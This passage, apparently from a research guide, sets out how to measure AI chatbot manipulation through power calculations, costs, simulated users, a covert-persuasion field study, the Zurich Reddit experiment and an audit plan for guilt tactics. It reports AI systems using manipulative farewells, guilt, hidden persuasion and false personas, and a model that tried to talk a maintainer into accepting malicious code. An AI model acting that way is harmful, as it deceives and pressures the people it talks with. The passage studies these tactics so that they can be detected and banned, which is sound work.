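*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb and finds that the formulas become unreliable with fewer than about 20 human observations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which applies the idea to models that grade text, recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which is a correlation of about 0.63 or higher. At that threshold, the human sample is as informative as one roughly one and a half times its size.

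Simulations of human choices have so far saved much less. In one study that Hullman and colleagues review, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones made the sample worth at most 11,275 human decisions. That corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.35 by the formula above. A simulator can predict average effects well across experiments and still have a low ρ, because ρ depends on predicting which individuals will sign.

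Some versions of the method fix λ at 1, which can make the corrected estimate less precise than one from the human sample alone. If real and simulated outcomes vary equally and simulations are unlimited, the corrected estimate has 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the human-only estimate, or 1.4 times at a correlation of 0.3.

The starting attitude can also make a simulator look more useful than it is. If starting and final attitudes have a correlation of 0.8, ordinary regression adjustment already reduces the required sample by 64%. A simulator that just repeats the starting attitude would also reach a ρ of 0.8, but it would add nothing to that adjustment. Researchers should therefore calculate ρ after adjusting both the real and simulated outcomes for the starting attitude. A pilot with 100 people per arm can estimate this adjusted ρ to within about 0.2, enough to distinguish a simulator that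 barely reduces the remaining sample from one that could halve it.

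## What each design costs and how far its result carries

The cost of a human experiment depends mostly on how small an effect it has to detect. A few dozen people may be enough to compare a manipulative farewell with a plain one, but comparing two similar tactics can take thousands. Researchers usually pay participants for their attention, so a tactic that works on them may not work on people who use a chatbot for their own reasons.

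### How many people a comparison needs

Let d be the tactic's effect in standard deviations of the outcome. With n people per arm, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) in the same units. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level (80% power), the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n ≈ 15.7 / d².

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the sample.

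| Comparison | d | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of missing out or a plain goodbye (extra time in the chat) | 1.02 | 15 |
| Emotional neglect or a plain goodbye (extra time in the chat) | 0.38 | 109 |
| Two strategies 2.3 points apart, if the standard deviation is 20 points | 0.115 | about 1,200 |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion or none | 0.034 | about 13,600 |

The first two effects come from De Freitas and colleagues, but repeating their strongest comparison with 15 people per arm would be unwise. At least three quarters of their control group wrote nothing after the goodbye, and the rule works poorly for such skewed data in small samples. Published effects also tend to be too large, because chance overestimates are more likely to be statistically significant. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would change a decision.

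For a yes-or-no outcome with rates p₁ and p₂, the equivalent rule is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

In the invented petition experiment, guilt raised signing from 35% to 38%. Detecting that difference takes about 4,000 people per arm.

Adjusting for starting belief multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between starting and final belief. The third row's requirement of 1,200 people per arm falls to about 760 if r is 0.6, and to about 430 if r is 0.8.

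Ablations often need large samples because both arms still persuade. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, short replies reduced belief by an estimated 2.7 points more than the baseline did, and replies meant only to inform reduced it by 0.55 points more. If these were the true differences, detecting the first with 80% power would take about 5 times as many people, and detecting the second about 125 times as many. Even so, the researchers calculated that the data were about nine times as likely if informing and persuading worked equally well as under the alternative they had specified.

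Showing that a tactic has no effect worth caring about takes slightly more people than detecting one. If the true effect is zero, a study needs about 17/d² people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out effects larger than d in either direction. Testing whether a tactic affects two kinds of users differently takes four times as many people as testing its average effect, even if the two kinds are equally common and the two effects differ by as much as the average effect.

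### Paying people and paying for tokens

De Freitas and colleagues paid each of the 1,178 people in their first farewell experiment $3, or $3,534 in all. They also paid 17 cents for every minute of chat after the goodbye, but didn't announce this bonus in advance because it might have encouraged people to stay. Participants stayed an extra 53 seconds on average, so the bonuses came to roughly $180. Recruitment platforms also charge a fee.

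Shorter sessions can cost much less. In their follow-up experiment, De Freitas and colleagues paid participants $3 for a 15-minute chat and $1.50 for a 5-minute one, and the fear-of-missing-out tactic worked equally well after both. They paid $1 in the study where people only read an exchange.

At $3 a person, detecting the 2.3-point gap between strategies costs about $7,100, or $2,600 if r is 0.8 and the analysis adjusts for starting belief. Detecting the 3-point effect on signing costs about $24,000. If researchers instead randomize guilt at every refusal, and a typical chat contains two refusals, they need about 3,800 people to detect a 3-point effect on an acceptance rate near 30%. That costs about $11,000 but measures a different quantity, the effect at a refusal.

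Participants can also hold several conversations each. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people in their contest between AI and expert persuaders. Repeated conversations reduce recruitment costs, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so three conversations with one person are usually less informative than one with each of three people. In-person work is more expensive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studied a chatbot that adapted to people's heart rate and pupil size. Its 24 participants each held four conversations and received an A$20 gift card. With so few people, even a within-person comparison can reliably detect only a large effect.

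Simulated users need no payment, but AI companies charge for every token their models read or write. Both the chatbot and the simulated user reread the conversation at each turn. Suppose a conversation has seven turns, each model has 500 tokens of instructions, and the simulated user writes 50 tokens per turn and the chatbot 300. The models then read about 25,000 tokens and write about 2,500, including a final question about the outcome. Prices vary widely between models and change often, but at an assumed $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the conversation costs 7.5 cents, one fortieth of the $3 for a human participant.

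At that price, the 12,000 simulated conversations in the earlier example would cost $900. Correcting for user drift can add a lot to this, because Lin and colleagues' method reruns every persona in both arms each time it adds traits. An initial run and three reruns would cost $3,600, nearly as much as the participants in the first farewell experiment were paid in total. Placebo arms and additional simulators would raise the cost further.

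Weighting ordinary chat logs also costs money. Estimating the probability of guilt at one turn by generating 200 replies, each with 2,000 tokens to read and 300 to write, costs $1.40 at the same prices, or $5,600 for 4,000 turns. None of these figures includes staff time for building the ablation and checking labels, which may well cost more than paying participants in a small study.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

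Most experiments in this field measure what happens in one session that participants know is part of a study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment that was closer to ordinary use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

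Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

If the three groups were the same size, each had about 1,050 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two of them was about 0.085 standard deviations before any adjustment for earlier views. Hidden persuasion may therefore have had no effect, and its effect was probably less than a third of the open conversation's. The experiment is strong evidence of a large gap between the two kinds of persuasion, but it doesn't show exactly how small the hidden effect was.

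### Exposure, concealment, dose and delay

The chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and the average includes everyone who never mentioned it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate receiving a message from accepting it. In the simplest case,

average effect = share of users who receive the message × effect on those users.

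If about 9% of users had discussed the policy, and the hidden arguments had moved them as much as the open conversation did, the average would have been 0.034. Researchers could test this explanation by using the chat logs to compare users who raised the policy with the persuasive chatbot to those who raised it with the unmodified one. This comparison is valid if the two chatbots behaved identically until the policy first came up.

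Concealment may also have weakened the arguments, since a chatbot that has to seem neutral can't argue openly for one side. In the bookshop experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the chatbot that hid its intent still had about 40% of the effect of open persuasion, so persuasion can work when the intent is hidden. Concealment can even help the persuader by keeping users off their guard. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a small amount of education about AI made people harder to persuade, and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's UK experiment, disclosing a chatbot's goal halved its effect.

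The dose probably differed too. A passing question about a policy leaves room for one or two counterarguments, while an openly persuasive conversation may contain dozens of claims. Persuasion clearly depends on how hard the model argues. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for a side had a large persuasive effect, but models that answered normally had no detectable effect. The result ruled out effects as large as the smallest one the researchers had said in advance would interest them.

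The last difference is the delay between hearing an argument and reporting a view. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so participants presumably reported their views soon afterward, while some of the hidden arguments could have been weeks old. In the 2025 UK study, around 40% of the effect remained after a month, so delay alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

These explanations can also combine. If concealment reduced the effect to 40% of its size, and delay reduced what remained to 40% again, an effect of 0.36 would shrink to about 0.058. Then 59% of users, instead of 9%, would have to discuss the policy to produce the observed 0.034. These percentages are borrowed and only illustrative, but they show that the same average is consistent with very different explanations.

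Researchers could separate the explanations by having everyone discuss the policy with the chatbot once, so that exposure is the same for all. They would randomly assign the chatbot to argue openly or covertly, with the same number of claims in both versions. They would then measure attitudes immediately in a random half of each group and a month later in the other half. Another pair of arms could vary the number of claims.

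### Two readings of the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion." Some US campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections, and one reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Even if each voter who replied had shifted by 21 points, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been less than 0.4 points.

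Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated ads, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is much weaker evidence, because an ad isn't a conversation and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point persuasion effect.

AI persuasion can still be useful to campaigns when exposure is low. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, lists getting people's attention as one of several bottlenecks, but cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. The estimated cost per persuaded voter is $48 to $75 with a language model, a real but not revolutionary saving over the $100 for traditional methods.

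*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reviews dozens of the institute's studies, with more than 80,000 participants, and lists real cases in which people have used AI for extremist recruitment and influence operations. It also describes a cybersecurity test during which a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. An average over thousands of people is a poor measure of that kind of risk, because persuading one person could be enough.

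The two readings mostly apply to different situations. The field experiment is better evidence on whether a general-purpose chatbot can shift political opinion by arguing covertly when a subject happens to come up. Companion apps and shopping assistants already have the user's attention, and a manipulative farewell can reach everyone who says goodbye. A regulator should therefore measure exposure in the product in question instead of applying the tenfold gap to every tactic.

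### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, whose users didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers wanted to avoid the artificial setting of paid studies. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, argues that paid crowdworkers know they are being observed and may behave differently as a result. The experiment suggests that this concern was justified.

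The AI wrote 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one arm, a separate model inferred personal details such as the poster's age, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. Its instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

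The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging." It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Reddit announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee said it would adopt a stricter review process and consult online communities before future experiments.

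The researchers said in their defense that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university called the risks minimal and the insights important. Critics replied that the researchers had manipulated people without consent and damaged a community that depends on trust. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the experiment unethical but see a need for experiments in the public interest.

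The critics have the stronger case. Researchers could have asked people to join a long study of online discussion and told them that some details would stay secret until the end. Such volunteers may behave a little differently, but that modest loss of realism is less serious than deceiving people who never agreed to take part. The moderators also said they were happy to help researchers who approach them first. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, although such a test can't show whether anyone changes their mind.

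The experiment had scientific weaknesses too. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. A comment could have influenced whether someone deleted their post, so this exclusion may have biased the results. The AI comments changed the poster's view in 9% to 18% of cases, depending on the arm, compared with 3% for human comments. But the researchers randomized only which kind of AI comment a post received, so the comparison with people isn't experimental. The arms with and without personal details had almost the same success rate (18% and 17%). With about 160 posts in each, the margin of error for the difference was about 8 points.

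*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later studied the persuasive tactics in the AI's comments. The experiment didn't randomize those tactics, so the comments can't show which ones worked.

### Consent, debriefing and people at risk

A study of manipulation usually has to hide some details from participants, because people who know exactly which tactic to expect may resist it. They can still consent to talking with an AI, to having some details withheld and to the kinds of distress the conversation might cause. They should be able to leave at any time without losing their pay. *Sensed but Not Told* concealed the chatbot's use of body signals during part of each session, then told participants about it and debriefed them at the end.

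Researchers can't count on participants to notice that a model has misled them. In Costello and colleagues' study of truthful and invented evidence, people rated the AI as more informative and collaborative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. A later correction reversed the increase in belief, which is good evidence that debriefing can work. It may work less well on choices, since telling shoppers which books the chatbot had promoted reduced the share who kept their chosen book by only about 5 percentage points. Researchers should therefore measure the outcome again after debriefing and offer more help if the effect remains.

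Even a short experiment with ordinary adults can upset some of them. After the first farewell experiment, participants discussed it on Reddit, and one wrote that the chatbot was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left. Screening out people with a history of abuse or mental illness would reduce this risk, but the result would then say little about the users a companion app may harm most. A reasonable compromise is to start with a mild version of the tactic and people at low risk, watch for distress, and involve clinicians before recruiting anyone more vulnerable. (The Reddit discussion could also have revealed the tactic to people who joined the later experiments, which recruited from the same platform.)

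Instructions to the model can reduce harm, but they may also remove the treatment. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told AI agents not to manipulate, deceive or threaten participants, or aggressively warn them that they would regret their choices. Researchers studying guilt can't ban every emotional appeal, but they can forbid threats and false claims in both arms and limit how often the model uses guilt.

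Some persuasion is too dangerous to test on people. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the safety organization FAR.AI, describes human experiments as realistic but expensive and ethically difficult, and simulated beliefs as unreliable. It instead measures whether models attempt to persuade. For topics such as terrorism, a company has enough reason to stop the attempts without knowing how often they succeed.

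### Choosing a design

The costs below use the payments and token prices given above and leave out staff time.

| Design | Question it answers | Main assumption | Typical failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled transcripts | How often does the model use the tactic? | The labels are accurate | Someone treats a correlation as an effect | Labeling only |
| Weighted logs | What would have happened if the model had chosen differently? | The log contains everything the model saw | The model almost never makes one of the choices | About $5,600 for 4,000 turns |
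| Randomized conversations | Does using the tactic change uptake? | The arms differ only in the tactic | A bundled change, or exclusions after the chat | About $24,000 to detect 3 points |
| Turn-by-turn randomization | When does the tactic work? | The software records eligibility and probabilities correctly | Earlier appeals change the effect of later ones | About $11,000 to detect 3 points at a refusal |
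| Replay with new people | What does one changed message do? | New readers react like the original users | The readers lack the original users' motives | $2,000 to $6,000 to detect about 6 points |
| Replay with simulated users | How does a model's reply change? | The simulator reacts like people | User drift, or a reaction to odd wording | Under $150 for 2,000 continuations |
| Simulated conversations | Which versions deserve a human test? | The simulator separates strong tactics from weak ones | Effects that don't exist in people | About $900 for 12,000 conversations |
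| Field experiment | Does the tactic matter in ordinary use? | Exposure in the study resembles exposure in the product | Too few users encounter the tactic | Weeks of running time and often the largest sample |

Randomized conversations are the best choice for deciding whether to ban a tactic. Most of the other designs help prepare for that experiment or explain its result. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) gives the usual reason for starting with simulators, which is that tests on live users are prohibitively expensive and risky. That is true of trying an untested model on thousands of customers, but much less true of a $3,500 experiment with informed volunteers.

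### A plan for one suspected tactic

Suppose an auditor suspects that a fundraising chatbot uses guilt when people refuse to donate. The plan below starts with the steps that need the fewest resources. Its numerical limits are examples, and the auditor should set the real ones before collecting data.

1. Decide whether anyone would defend the tactic if it turned out to work. If not, remove it and stop, because the experiment would expose people to guilt without affecting the decision.

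2. Write a labeling rule, have two people apply it to the same 200 messages, and then label 500 conversations. If agreement is below 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, rewrite the rule before going on. Stop if the tactic is too rare to matter. If guilt appears in 2% of conversations and raises donations there by 10 points, a ban would change the overall rate by only 0.2 points. This rule doesn't apply if even one success could do serious harm.

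3. Choose the comparison, the outcome and the smallest effect that would justify a ban, and calculate the sample. If the budget can't cover it, stop or choose a more precise outcome. A study that is too small will probably be inconclusive.

4. Build a version without guilt and run both versions, along with a placebo rewrite, on simulated users. Don't tell these users how the conversation should end. *Controllable User Simulation* warns that a simulated user told to end up frustrated may act frustrated even when the chatbot does everything right. Stop and rebuild if the share of conversations with guilt differs by less than 40 percentage points, or if message length differs by more than 10%. Don't drop the investigation just because the simulated users ignored the guilt.

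5. Get ethical approval and run a pilot with 100 people per arm. Use it to check the manipulation, the dropout rate and participants' distress. Stop if distress exceeds the agreed limit. Ignore the difference in donations, whose margin of error will be about 13 points.

6. Run the full randomized experiment, with one early look at the results when half the data are in. Stop then only if people are being harmed or the p-value is below 0.001. Checking five times at the usual 5% level would raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%. At the end, stop investigating if the confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to justify a ban. If the interval includes both zero and effects of that size, report the result as inconclusive.

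7. If guilt works, ask whether knowing when or why would change the decision. A company that will ban guilt anyway can stop here. One that wants to keep mild appeals can randomize them at each refusal, or use a four-arm experiment to separate guilt from the request for a reply.

8. If the decision depends on the effect in ordinary use, run a field experiment with consenting users and record how many encounter the tactic. Fix the end date in advance, and stop earlier if complaints or signs of distress pass the agreed limit. If few users encounter guilt but it strongly affects those who do, report both numbers, because the average alone would hide the harm to that group.
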